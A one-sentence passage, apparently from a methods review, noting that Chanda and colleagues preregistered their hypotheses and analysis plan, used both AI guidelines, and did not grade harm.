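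Chanda and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data and used both AI guidelines, although their study did not grade harm.
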